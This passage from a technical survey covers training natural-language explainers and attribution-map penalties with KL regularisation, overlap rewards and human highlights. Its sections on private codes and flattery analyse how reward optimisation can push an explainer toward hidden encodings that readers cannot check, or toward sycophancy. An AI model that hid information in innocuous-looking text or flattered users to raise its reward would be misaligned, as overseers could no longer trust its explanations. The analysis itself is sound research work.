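When β is small, this average gives heavy weight to the best completions. Suppose that 99% of the reference model's completions of an opening phrase have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 1. The ordinary average reward is 0.01. With β = 0.1, $Q$ is 0.54, so a 1% chance of a good completion is enough to give the opening phrase a high value.

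### Reading the optimum as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model supplies the prior, which is the probability of each explanation before accounting for its usefulness. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the likelihood, and $p^*$ is the posterior. Since a likelihood can't exceed 1, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) first shifts the reward so that its maximum is 0, which changes $Z$ but not $p^*$.

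The interpretation is literal when β = 1 and the reward is the log-probability that a second model gives to the correct answer, $y$. Then $\exp(r(e))$ is just $p(y \mid e)$, and

$$p^*(e) = \frac{\pi_0(e)\,p(y \mid e)}{\sum_{e'} \pi_0(e')\,p(y \mid e')} = p(e \mid y)$$

When β = 1, the best explainer writes each text with probability proportional to the text's probability under the reference model multiplied by $p(y \mid e)$, the probability of the answer given that text. Any other β raises $p(y \mid e)$ to the power $1/\beta$, so setting β = 0.1 has the same effect as counting a single correct answer as ten independent observations. Explainers of activations can use the negative squared reconstruction error as their reward. Then $\exp(r/\beta)$ has the shape of a normal distribution with variance β/2 in each coordinate, so choosing a small β amounts to assuming that a good description permits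 almost perfect reconstruction.

Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If the target gives high probability to unreadable text, a better training algorithm will only produce that text more reliably. They concede that this view offers little guidance on setting β.

The approximation can also fail when the target is good, because a real explainer can rarely match $p^*$ exactly. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them correct, and compares two imperfect models. The first is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct outputs. The second is correct 98% of the time but produces the same output 88% of the time. When β falls below about 0.064, the second model scores higher on the objective.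 Similarly, an explainer might give one stock explanation for everything. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes part of the problem to the target, whose probability tends to concentrate when β is low and several outputs earn equal rewards.

### A private code against a readable explanation

A private code is wording that a trained reader model can decode although its ordinary meaning is false or absent. Suppose a readable explanation has a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward of 0.6, because the second model sometimes misunderstands it. A private code has a reference probability of 0.000001 and a reward of 1.0. The odds of code to readable text are then

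$$0.0001 \times \exp\!\left(\frac{0.4}{\beta}\right)$$

| β | Odds of code to readable text |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.043 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 62 |
| 0.02 | 48,500 |

The break-even value is 0.4 divided by log 10,000. Small changes in β near this value have very large effects. Going from 0.05 to 0.03 multiplies the odds by about 200. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why reward training can seem to change a model's behaviour suddenly. If these two texts were the only options, the average reward would rise from 0.69 to 0.99 over that range, and someone who tuned β by reward alone would take the change for an improvement.

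The penalty may work less well in practice than in this example. There are usually many possible codes and many readable paraphrases, and the outcome depends on the total reference probability of each group. If there were a thousand codes, each as unlikely as the one above, and only one readable text, the odds of getting a code would be a thousand times higher. A code also need not look strange at any particular point. In a text of 100 tokens, a code is ten thousand times less likely than the readable version if each token is only about 9% less likely than its counterpart. A reader might notice only slightly odd phrasing.

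Updating the reference model during training weakens the penalty further. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each of $k$ rounds uses the previous round's optimum as its reference, the result is the optimum for β/$k$. Three rounds at β = 0.1 would raise the odds in favour of the code from 0.005 to about 16. The derivation assumes every round reaches its optimum. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference and lowering β achieved matching rewards on the training measure, but resetting gave a significantly higher true reward.

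### Likely text is not the same as true text

For two explanations with equal reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the odds are those of the reference model, whatever the value of β. For the classifier that judges film reviews by the film's title, "The acting is dreadful" and "reviews of this film are always negative" may both lead a second model to answer "negative". If they earn equal reward, and the reference model gives the sentence about acting a probability of 0.01 and the one about the film's reviews 0.0001, the optimal explainer writes the false explanation 100 times as often as the true one. Only a reward that depends on what the classifier used could favour the true explanation.

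The reference model's habits survive in the same way. Let $g(e)$ be 1 if an explanation has some trait and 0 if it does not. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives how much the trait's frequency changes at the optimum, which in the present notation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\ \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

A trait that is uncorrelated with the exponentiated reward keeps its original frequency. This fits the bolded topic headings that persisted in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explainer, since headings may neither help nor hurt reconstruction much. But a slight link with reward can make a trait much more common. Suppose 10% of the reference model's explanations flatter the reader, and these receive a reward of 0.7 while the rest receive 0.6. At β = 0.05, the optimal explainer flatters 45% of the time.

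### Supervised training on human explanations

Instead of using a reward, researchers can train the explainer to reproduce explanations that people wrote. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the human texts, which splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{e \sim h}[\log \pi(e)] = \mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, \pi) + H(h)$$

Here $h$ is the distribution of human explanations and $H(h)$ is its entropy, which training can't change. As Korbak and colleagues note, supervised training therefore minimises a KL divergence too, but from human to model. The loss increases when the explainer gives a low probability to anything people write. Most datasets have only one or a few explanations per input, however, so giving a high probability to an equally good paraphrase doesn't reduce the loss unless that paraphrase is in the data.

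Zhao and colleagues argue that this loss favours frequent, generic phrases, and that training on customer reviews makes explainers too positive because most reviews are positive. In one of their examples, a recommender predicts a rating of 2 out of 5 and the matching human review reads "the staff was very good". The supervised loss does not depend on the predicted rating, so an explainer that copies the review scores perfectly while contradicting the prediction it is supposed to explain. Zhao and colleagues therefore train on reviews first, then use reinforcement learning to reward agreement with the rating, with a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised model. Human explanations then shape the reference model, and the reward determines which of that model's likely texts are favoured.

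A supervised target can be something other than a human explanation. Latcinnik and Berant trained one version of their generator to write the correct answer. The resulting text is useful to the classifier but doesn't explain why the answer is right.

### Text overlap as a reward or a filter

Overlap measures compare an explanation directly with a human one. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Both can be expressed as an F1 score, like token F1 for highlights. For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of the explanation's sequences that also occur in the human text. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the explanation is shorter than the human text.

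Like hard IoU, these scores don't work with gradient descent, but they do work with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each sampled text. However, the wrong text may get a high score. The table compares four candidates with the human explanation "the film is not good". The BLEU-2 column uses sequences of at most two words.

| Candidate | Single-word F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU |
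|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the film is good" | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0 |
| "this film is not good" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| "good not is film the" | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| "I disliked this movie" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Single-word F1 scores the opposite claim, "the film is good", above a correct paraphrase, "I disliked this movie", and gives the scrambled sentence a perfect score. BLEU handles the negation better because dropping "not" also breaks up longer word sequences, but it gives all three sentences zero. Adding more human explanations as references helps only partly. With "I didn't like this movie" as another reference, the paraphrase's single-word F1 rises to 0.67, still below the 0.89 for the opposite claim.

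Overlap can still be useful for training despite such cases. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU as the reward for teaching language models to follow instructions, and matched the results of both supervised training and reinforcement learning with a trained reward model across three base models and four benchmarks. This suggests that, over many varied prompts, better answers tend to share more wording with good references. Overlap is riskier for explanations, because a single "not" can reverse their meaning, and Camburu and colleagues found BLEU unreliable for evaluating them.

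An overlap score also changes the reward in the formula for the optimum, whereas a KL penalty keeps the reference probabilities in it. If the readable explanation in the earlier example has an overlap of 0.5 with a human one and the private code has none, adding 0.8 times the overlap to the reward gives both texts a reward of 1.0. The code then has no advantage, so the odds stay at 0.0001 for every β. The overlap score requires a human explanation for each training example, which a KL penalty does not.

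A filter keeps only sampled explanations whose score, on the same measure, is above a threshold. It preserves the original proportions among those that pass. Dymetman shows that the KL-penalised optimum approaches this distribution when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail and β tends to zero. The filter still has the measure's errors. With a threshold of 0.5 on single-word F1, "the film is good" passes and "I disliked this movie" fails.

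### Explanations as latent variables

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, start from a probability model in which a classifier predicts a label $y$ from an input $x$ and an explanation $e$. For most training examples the explanation is latent, meaning that nobody has recorded it. Summing over every possible explanation is impossible, so they maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of the label:

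$$\log p(y \mid x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{e \sim q}[\log p(y \mid x, e)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(e \mid x, y) \,\|\, p(e \mid x)\big)$$

The generator $q$ uses the correct label to write explanations, while the prior $p(e \mid x)$ is the probability of an explanation given only the input. The right-hand side is the KL-penalised objective again, with the classifier's log-probability as the reward and the prior as the reference model. Here the rules of probability fix the penalty weight at 1.

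At that weight, a private code has little chance against readable text. Suppose the correct label has probability 0.6 given the readable text and 1 given the code, but the code is 10,000 times less likely under the prior. The odds of the code relative to the text are then 0.0001 × 1/0.6, or about 0.00017. For even odds, the code would have to make the correct label 10,000 times more probable than the text does.

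Training starts with a small set of human explanations, between 70 and 203 per dataset, and then alternates between two steps. One step moves the generator towards the posterior over explanations, which is proportional to $p(y \mid x, e)\,p(e \mid x)$. Suppose the correct label is "negative". The explanation "the acting is dreadful" has a prior of 0.6 and leads the classifier to that label with probability 0.9, while "the plot is moving" has a prior of 0.4 and leads to it with probability 0.1. The posterior probability of the first explanation is then 0.54/0.58, or 93%. For examples that have a human explanation, the generator learns to reproduce it. The other step holds the generator fixed and trains the classifier on the generator's explanations.

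The prior should tie the explanations to human ones. Zhou and colleagues used retrieval for it, taking the explanations attached to the ten most similar sentences, rather than fitting a text generator, because they found that generating explanations without the label often gave irrelevant or misleading text. Taken literally, retrieval gives zero probability to any sentence outside the retrieved set, so the KL term would be infinite for a generator that writes something new. The bound is therefore better understood as the motivation for the method than as the exact quantity it optimises.

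The penalty also makes the generated explanations resemble human ones in form more than in content. Many of the human explanations are rules about word positions, for example that the phrase "is a part of the" appears between two marked terms. The trained generator picked up this style. For a sentence whose correct label links a woman to her job as a journalist, it wrote that the word "family" comes right after the word referring to her. This is true and looks like the human explanations, but it doesn't justify the label.

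Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may produce text that seems to fit a label without describing how the classifier reached it. They expect the shared training to reduce the problem, since the classifier learns from generated explanations. At test time, however, the classifier predicts a label from retrieved explanations, and the generator writes one for the user only afterwards.

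## Controlled comparisons: how the choice of penalty changes accuracy

A penalty's formula determines which attribution maps raise the loss, but researchers can't tell from it whether training on that loss will produce a better classifier. They test this by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the penalty or the highlights. The results depend on the task, on how the model computes its attribution map and, to a worrying degree, on chance.

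### Six penalties on two tasks

In 2022, Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird-Base, a BERT-style language model that accepts inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. They combined each of six penalties with each of three kinds of attribution map: input times gradient, attention weights from the final layer, and scores from a trained extractor. With the addition of a model trained without a penalty, this made 19 configurations per task, each trained from three random seeds.

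The sentiment models were trained on SST, a set of short film reviews, and tested out of distribution on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and Movies, a set of long film reviews. The inference models were trained on e-SNLI and also tested on MNLI, whose sentence pairs come from more varied speech and writing. Sentiment results are given as accuracy and inference results as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. The ± values are standard deviations over the three runs.

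| Map | Penalty | SST | Movies | Amazon | Yelp | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 94.22 ± 0.77 | 89.83 ± 6.79 | 90.72 ± 1.36 | 92.07 ± 2.66 | 76.18 ± 1.28 | 46.15 ± 4.38 |
| Gradient | MSE | 94.29 ± 0.05 | 90.00 ± 5.63 | 90.58 ± 0.77 | 92.17 ± 0.64 | 78.98 ± 1.00 | 54.23 ± 2.67 |
| Gradient | MAE | 94.11 ± 0.38 | 95.50 ± 1.32 | 92.02 ± 0.25 | 94.55 ± 0.30 | 78.77 ± 1.01 | 52.41 ± 4.50 |
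| Gradient | Huber | 94.19 ± 0.19 | 91.83 ± 3.75 | 90.43 ± 1.45 | 92.38 ± 2.11 | 78.99 ± 0.81 | 53.97 ± 3.11 |
| Gradient | BCE | 94.15 ± 0.53 | 92.00 ± 6.98 | 90.70 ± 1.19 | 91.82 ± 2.30 | 79.07 ± 0.83 | 53.68 ± 4.15 |
| Gradient | KL | 94.62 ± 0.61 | 93.00 ± 2.18 | 91.63 ± 0.51 | 93.55 ± 1.69 | 73.68 ± 4.77 | 46.57 ± 1.35 |
| Gradient | Order | 94.37 ± 0.11 | 84.50 ± 10.15 | 89.47 ± 2.71 | 87.95 ± 6.36 | 79.11 ± 0.87 | 55.26 ± 3.56 |
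| Attention | MSE | 94.71 ± 0.75 | 95.83 ± 1.15 | 91.88 ± 0.53 | 94.70 ± 0.18 | 76.04 ± 0.43 | 48.60 ± 2.55 |
| Attention | MAE | 93.89 ± 0.89 | 96.17 ± 2.02 | 92.18 ± 0.59 | 94.75 ± 0.22 | 76.94 ± 0.89 | 50.26 ± 3.14 |
| Attention | Huber | 93.92 ± 0.94 | 96.00 ± 0.00 | 91.93 ± 0.75 | 94.55 ± 0.78 | 76.54 ± 1.04 | 50.32 ± 2.12 |
| Attention | BCE | 94.89 ± 0.71 | 94.83 ± 0.58 | 91.55 ± 1.56 | 93.92 ± 1.14 | 76.17 ± 0.65 | 51.28 ± 2.06 |
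| Attention | KL | 94.29 ± 0.65 | 96.67 ± 0.76 | 91.43 ± 0.71 | 94.58 ± 0.51 | 77.35 ± 0.59 | 49.66 ± 2.47 |
| Attention | Order | 94.92 ± 0.35 | 95.50 ± 0.71 | 91.45 ± 0.00 | 93.90 ± 0.92 | 76.76 ± 0.12 | 50.66 ± 2.55 |
| Extractor | MSE | 93.81 ± 1.20 | 82.50 ± 8.23 | 85.08 ± 7.22 | 82.32 ± 10.43 | 74.20 ± 1.86 | 46.98 ± 2.11 |
| Extractor | MAE | 94.65 ± 0.46 | 94.50 ± 0.50 | 90.15 ± 1.19 | 92.07 ± 1.59 | 73.28 ± 1.23 | 44.23 ± 0.89 |
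| Extractor | Huber | 94.03 ± 0.93 | 88.67 ± 6.81 | 87.93 ± 4.45 | 89.90 ± 4.88 | 73.75 ± 2.47 | 46.73 ± 2.15 |
| Extractor | BCE | 94.05 ± 0.55 | 74.67 ± 14.49 | 86.37 ± 3.59 | 83.55 ± 6.38 | 69.05 ± 1.64 | 40.94 ± 1.15 |
| Extractor | KL | 94.23 ± 0.47 | 91.00 ± 6.08 | 90.12 ± 1.19 | 93.35 ± 1.18 | 74.69 ± 1.31 | 47.03 ± 3.09 |
| Extractor | Order | 93.96 ± 0.75 | 91.83 ± 5.92 | 86.95 ± 5.20 | 90.18 ± 5.77 | 72.86 ± 0.75 | 44.41 ± 2.13 |

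On SST, every configuration scored between 93.81 and 94.92, so the penalties made almost no difference to in-distribution accuracy. They made more difference on the other sentiment datasets, Amazon, Yelp and Movies, where the unpenalised model averaged 90.9. With attention maps, all six penalties averaged between 93.4 and 94.4. The range was 87.3 to 94.0 with gradient maps and 81.5 to 92.2 with the trained extractor. The gap between the best and worst penalties was therefore about one point with attention maps and more than ten points with the trained extractor.

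Joshi and colleagues trained the extractor only for plausibility and task performance, to save computing time, and they suspect this is why it did badly. Without a fidelity objective, its scores did not have to reflect what the classifier used.

On natural language inference, the gradient maps gave the best results. Order loss raised the MNLI score from 46.15 to 55.26, although with the same maps it was the worst penalty for sentiment. KL was second to MAE on sentiment, but it lowered the e-SNLI score from 76.18 to 73.68 and left the MNLI score almost unchanged.

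### How much of this is chance

Joshi and colleagues report that no penalty significantly raised in-distribution performance, while many significantly raised performance on unseen datasets. They used a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads, and a threshold of p < 0.05. Applying this test to the printed averages and spreads doesn't support their claims. The largest gain on Movies, from attention with KL, has a p-value of about 0.11, and none of the sentiment gains on unseen data has a p-value below 0.05. However, order loss with gradient maps has p-values of about 0.03 on MNLI and 0.02 on e-SNLI, which is an in-distribution test. Five of the six gradient penalties raised e-SNLI performance by 2.6 to 2.9 points, and all five gains are significant by this test.

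The sentiment results are inconclusive mainly because the unpenalised model varied so much between runs, with a spread of 6.79 points on Movies. One poor run out of three could account for much of its low average. All six attention penalties had spreads of about 2 points or less on that dataset. If more seeds confirmed this, the penalty's main benefit might be to prevent bad runs, which matters to someone who can train only once.

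The table also shows how noisy the scores are, because some of the penalties are nearly equivalent. The printed formulas for BCE and KL are the same for binary highlights, yet BCE scored 74.67 and KL 91.00 on Movies with the trained extractor, and 79.07 and 73.68 respectively on e-SNLI with gradient maps. Huber loss is half of MSE here, but the two still differ by 6 points on Movies with the extractor. Smaller gaps between different penalties are therefore hard to interpret.

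Joshi and colleagues offer an explanation for why MAE did well on sentiment, where it had the highest average on unseen data for all three kinds of map. A binary highlight gives every marked word the same value, but some words matter more than others, so a model needs to be able to score them differently. They argue that most penalties punish any deviation too heavily, order loss punishes it too lightly, and MAE is the best compromise. But they also list MAE among the penalties that are too strict.

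The gradients weaken the explanation further. When a marked word's score after the sigmoid is 0.9, MAE pushes its raw score up five times as strongly as MSE does. MAE therefore leaves less room for intermediate scores than MSE, even though MAE did better. With attention maps, the choice between MAE and KL made little difference, as MAE averaged 94.37 on the unseen datasets and KL averaged 94.23.

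### Altered examples and templates

Contrast sets change one thing at a time, whereas a dataset from another website differs from the training data in many ways at once. Someone edits a test example slightly to change its meaning, and the model counts as consistent on that example only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly.

On contrast sets made from IMDb film reviews, consistency rose from 73.90% without a penalty to 81.48% for gradient maps with MAE and 81.76% for attention with BCE. It fell to 29.30% for the trained extractor with BCE, with a spread of 33 points, so at least one run must have failed badly.

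Results on the inference contrast sets were less encouraging. Gradient maps with order loss raised accuracy on the edited examples from 43.73% to 52.78%, but consistency, the share of sets the model got entirely right, slipped from 16.84% to 16.20%. If the penalty had taught the model how small changes in wording affect meaning, both figures should have risen.

Joshi and colleagues also used test sentences that other researchers had built from templates, each targeting one ability such as handling typos, negation or changed names. With gradient maps, every penalty lowered the average failure rate on both tasks, and order loss did best overall. Results for attention were mixed, and with the trained extractor, the model made more errors than the unpenalised model.

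The penalties barely reduced some failures. When a template negated the first sentence of an inference pair, the model failed 99.88% of the time without a penalty and 91.69% with the best one. Training with any of the penalties increased failures when a name or other entity in the second sentence was replaced. With order loss, that failure rate rose from 77.21% to 96.40%. e-SNLI highlights show which words mattered in a given pair, but not how the answer would change if one of those words were different.

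### Word lists in place of individual highlights

Joshi and colleagues also tried a single list of sentiment words instead of individual highlights. They merged two existing lists into one of about 170,000 words and phrases, and dropped 136 entries that one list rated positive and the other negative. The merged list marked at least one word in 93% of the SST training sentences.

For gradient maps with MAE, the word list scored 92.02, 94.10 and 95.83 on Amazon, Yelp and Movies, compared with 92.02, 94.55 and 95.50 for individual highlights. For attention maps with MAE, the list scored slightly lower than the highlights, with a gap of almost 2 points on Movies. For both kinds of map, consistency on the IMDb contrast sets was about 2 points higher with the list, which fits the paper's suggestion that a list carries a more general signal.

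The list did poorly on the template tests, perhaps because a list ignores context such as negation. On these tests, only attention with MAE had a lower average failure rate than the unpenalised model.

A different kind of list marks words the model should ignore. Hate-speech classifiers often react to words such as "Muslim" or "gay" regardless of context. Joshi and colleagues listed such identity terms as unimportant, counted every other word as important, and trained on posts from a white-supremacist forum. They measured bias by how much the false-positive rate for posts mentioning each group differed from the overall rate.

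Only order loss reduced this bias, from 1.11 to 0.56 on the training forum's test data. MSE, MAE, Huber and BCE increased it, to between 1.39 and 2.18. On posts from Gab, another platform, order loss also raised accuracy from 89.43% to 92.84%, while the other four lowered it. These results are consistent with the formulas. Order loss requires only that identity terms score below all other words. The other four penalise every ordinary word, including "the", that scores less than 1, even though the annotator only meant that a few terms should be ignored.

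Gains were smaller in named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations. With gradient maps, the mean absolute error (MAE) penalty raised performance from 77.24 to 78.34 on the training dataset and from 20.78 to 21.73 on an unseen one. The binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalty lowered performance on the training dataset to 64.53, with a spread of 13 points.

### How many highlights are needed

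Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of highlighted examples. Using gradient maps and MAE, Joshi and colleagues gave the sentiment model highlights for 5%, 15% or 50% of its training examples. When they chose the examples at random, accuracy on Movies was 92.39 with 5%, 86.22 with 15% and 89.78 with 50%, compared with 95.50 with all the highlights and 89.83 with none.

They also tried choosing the examples for which the unpenalised model's highest importance scores were lowest, roughly those where its attribution map shows no clear evidence. At 5%, this method scored 96.50 on Movies, slightly more than the fully highlighted set. At 50%, it scored only 93.50.

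It is unclear why ten times as many highlights would reduce accuracy. One possible explanation is how the researchers assembled training batches. At least a third of each batch had to be highlighted examples, so with a 5% budget the same few examples were repeated often. Changing the budget therefore changed both the amount of highlighted data and how often it was repeated.

Annotators could also spend their highlighting time labelling more examples. Starting from 1,000 labelled examples, Joshi and colleagues compared adding new labelled examples with adding highlights to existing ones. Their 178 crowdworkers took an average of 141 seconds to label an example and 110 seconds to highlight one whose label they already knew. According to the study, 30 minutes of highlighting gave about the same average benefit as 24 hours of labelling.

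At those speeds, 30 minutes covers 16 examples and 24 hours covers 615. New labels at first lowered accuracy, perhaps because these workers judged sentiment differently from the original annotators, so part of the apparent advantage of highlighting may be that it leaves the labels unchanged. With 48 hours available, however, labelling raised consistency on the IMDb contrast sets from 71.84% to 77.12%, compared with 73.39% for highlighting and 78.74% for collecting both.

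### Hard and soft highlights

Joshi and colleagues gave each training sentence a single binary highlight, whereas Muscato and colleagues studied training that preserves the disagreement between annotators. They used 20,000 English posts, each labelled normal, offensive or hate speech by three people, and 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, each labelled by two experts. The experts agreed with each other more closely than the English annotators did, on both labels and highlights.

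The study's main penalised method, SRA, trains one attention head of a BERT-size model to match the human highlight, with a penalty weight of 10. The hard version uses the majority's label and highlight, with cross-entropy for the label and MSE for the highlight. The soft versions use the proportions of annotators who chose each label and marked each word, with either soft cross-entropy or KL divergence for both label and highlight. A "union" version keeps the majority label but highlights every word that any annotator marked.

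The table shows ordinary accuracy, then soft accuracy, which gives credit for matching how the annotators split over labels. The last three columns describe the explanation. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well the attention scores rank marked words above unmarked ones. Higher is better in every column.

| Data | Highlights and loss | Accuracy | Soft accuracy | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
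|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Hard, MSE | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 |
| English | Union, MSE | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 |
| English | Soft, cross-entropy | 0.687 | 0.702 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.332 |
| English | Soft, KL | 0.684 | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 |
| Portuguese | Hard, MSE | 0.904 | 0.877 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.454 |
| Portuguese | Union, MSE | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.259 |
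| Portuguese | Soft, cross-entropy | 0.896 | 0.886 | 0.322 | 0.663 | 0.142 |
| Portuguese | Soft, KL | 0.909 | 0.876 | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.388 |

For the English posts, soft training with KL lost about one point of ordinary accuracy but gained 5 points of soft accuracy and improved both measures of plausibility. For the Portuguese comments, the hard version had the best explanation scores in the table. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer highlights do better on both hard and soft measures, but for SRA this holds better where annotators disagree more. Averaging the highlights of two experts who mostly mark the same words preserves little disagreement and may make an already good target less precise.

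The soft versions change both the labels and the highlights, so we can't tell from them which change helped. The union version is more informative because it keeps the majority label. In English, it raised soft accuracy from 0.644 to 0.692 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 0.696 to 0.674. In Portuguese, it didn't change soft accuracy. A larger highlight may stop an English model from becoming too confident in one label, but this is only a guess because each setting was run only once.

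Soft cross-entropy and KL should give almost the same result when the target sums to 1, but their token F1 scores in Portuguese are 0.322 and 0.655. Muscato and colleagues normalise the highlights before computing KL but give no formula for cross-entropy on highlights, so a difference in scaling could explain the gap.

A second method in the study, MRP, first trains the model to fill in hidden parts of the human highlight and then trains it on labels alone. In English, the hard version reached an accuracy of 0.704, slightly above SRA's 0.696, although its highlights agreed much less with human ones (an IoU-based score of 0.141, compared with SRA's 0.539). Joshi and colleagues cite a similar finding from *What to Learn, and How* by Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022), that maximising agreement with human highlights doesn't always improve task performance. Carton and colleagues also found that highlights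 vary in how much useful information they give a model, which is a reason to select which ones to train on.

All the configurations that Muscato and colleagues report use human highlights in some form, so their comparison can help someone choose between kinds of highlight, but it can't show whether highlights improve accuracy over ordinary training.

### Balancing fidelity and plausibility

A penalty for departing from human highlights can be combined with one for low fidelity. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) train a classifier together with an extractor that selects a fixed percentage of the words. They add three terms to the task loss. A binary cross-entropy term penalises disagreement with the human highlights, and the other two penalise poor results on the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests of fidelity.

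Selecting the top-scoring words is a discrete step, so it has no useful gradient. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini estimate one by adding random noise to the word scores and comparing the words selected before and after shifting the scores in the direction that reduces the loss. The classifier's errors can then change which words the extractor selects.

They tested all nine combinations of fidelity and plausibility weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on CoS-E, a dataset of multiple-choice common-sense questions. Plausibility tended to fall slightly as fidelity rose, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. The test results for three versions show the size of these changes. Lower sufficiency scores are better.

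| Trained for | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 61.35 | 0.699 | 0.183 | 0.210 |
| Fidelity | 63.21 | 0.384 | 0.280 | 0.000 |
| Both | 64.23 | 0.688 | 0.121 | 0.149 |

Adding the fidelity terms to the plausibility penalty barely lowered token F1 and recovered nearly 3 points of accuracy. Sufficiency improved, meaning that the selected words supported the answer better by themselves. But comprehensiveness fell below the level reached by training for plausibility alone, even though one of the terms rewards it directly. Removing the selected words therefore weakened the model's prediction less than it did under plausibility training alone.

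The composite score that Ghasemi Madani and Minervini use hides such changes. It rescales accuracy, fidelity and plausibility to between 0 and 1 and averages them, so a gain in one can cancel a loss in another. They claim a 3% improvement over earlier methods on CoS-E by this score, but in their results table, their best version scores 0.808 and the best earlier method scores 0.813.

On e-SNLI, the penalties barely changed accuracy but improved the explanations on all three measures. Token F1 rose from 0.254 to 0.792, comprehensiveness rose from 0.243 to 0.329, and sufficiency, where lower is better, fell from 0.205 to 0.059.

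| Test data | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.47 | 90.33 |
| MNLI | 74.65 | 74.10 |
| HANS | 67.09 | 66.06 |
| MNLI, edited to change the label | 82.66 | 82.11 |
| MNLI, edited to keep the label | 88.72 | 88.37 |
| 50 newly highlighted MNLI pairs | 76.00 | 78.00 |

According to the abstract, accuracy improves significantly on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, but the only gain in this comparison is two percentage points. The most telling test is HANS, whose sentence pairs are designed to catch models that predict that one sentence follows from another because they share words. A model that had learned to use the evidence people use should do better on these pairs, but accuracy fell by one percentage point.

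The highlights also still resembled human ones when the model was wrong. Token F1 was 0.80 for correct predictions and 0.70 for incorrect ones, while sufficiency worsened from 0.049 to 0.157. A user would see a fairly plausible highlight beside a wrong answer, with little sign that the highlighted words supported that answer less well.

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini supplied human highlights for between 0.1% and 100% of the training data and found that task performance declined as the share grew. They attribute this to the model having to learn from highlights instead of exploiting repeated patterns in the data. Plausibility didn't change much until the share passed 10%, and at 50% it was comparable to full supervision. Someone who wants human-looking highlights might therefore annotate only half the data, to lose less accuracy and reduce annotation costs.

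### Different baselines and untuned weights

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained the same base model on e-SNLI as Joshi and colleagues, but their unpenalised model scored much higher. Its macro F1 was 90.48 on e-SNLI and 74.80 on MNLI, compared with 76.18 and 46.15 in the earlier study. The difference on MNLI is three times the largest gain that Joshi and colleagues found from any penalty. Gradient maps with order loss may have corrected a weakness that better training would also have removed.

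However, the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini used a trained extractor with BCE, a combination that lowered performance on MNLI in both studies, by 5.2 points in the weaker model and 0.7 in the stronger. Settling whether the gain persists would require testing order loss on gradient maps with the stronger baseline, which neither study did.

Joshi and colleagues also fixed the penalty weight at 1 for every formula. In the earlier five-word example, model A's KL divergence is over 30 times its Huber loss, so equal weights can give penalties unequal influence on training. A penalty may have done badly only because it was too strong or too weak. The penalty also affected when training stopped, because Joshi and colleagues chose the stopping point by the sum of task loss and penalty on held-out data. Muscato and colleagues likewise used one weight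 for all their SRA losses. A fair test would tune the weight separately for each penalty, then compare the best versions on new data with many more than three seeds.

All three studies trained encoders with roughly a hundred million parameters. Muscato and colleagues chose theirs to allow comparison with earlier work, and left large generative models to future research. Those models already encode much more about language before this training, so highlights may add less information about which words matter. But they may also learn a shortcut more quickly from a small dataset, leaving more for the penalty to correct.

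Joshi and colleagues did not report how closely the penalised maps matched the human highlights or whether the maps were faithful to the model. Even a reliable gain in accuracy could therefore have come from something other than the model learning to use the highlighted words.

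## Control experiments: does the penalty change what the model relies on?

The argument for penalising attribution maps is that if the penalty makes the map resemble a human highlight, the model must be relying on the highlighted words and should therefore generalise better. Comparing accuracy with and without the penalty shows whether the penalty affects accuracy, but not whether it changes which words the model relies on.

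### Comparing the penalised map with others

If a model learns to rely more on the highlighted words, the change should also appear in attribution maps not used in training. Ferreira and colleagues looked for this change using the same base model and film-review training data as Joshi and colleagues, but with 15 training runs per setting instead of three.

The researchers penalised one of three maps at a time: attention weights from the top layer, attention rollout, or input times gradient. The first describes only the top layer, while attention rollout combines the weights of every layer and input times gradient also depends on the whole network. After training, they computed two further maps, ALTI and DecompX, which follow each word's influence through the layers but take too much time and memory to use in training.

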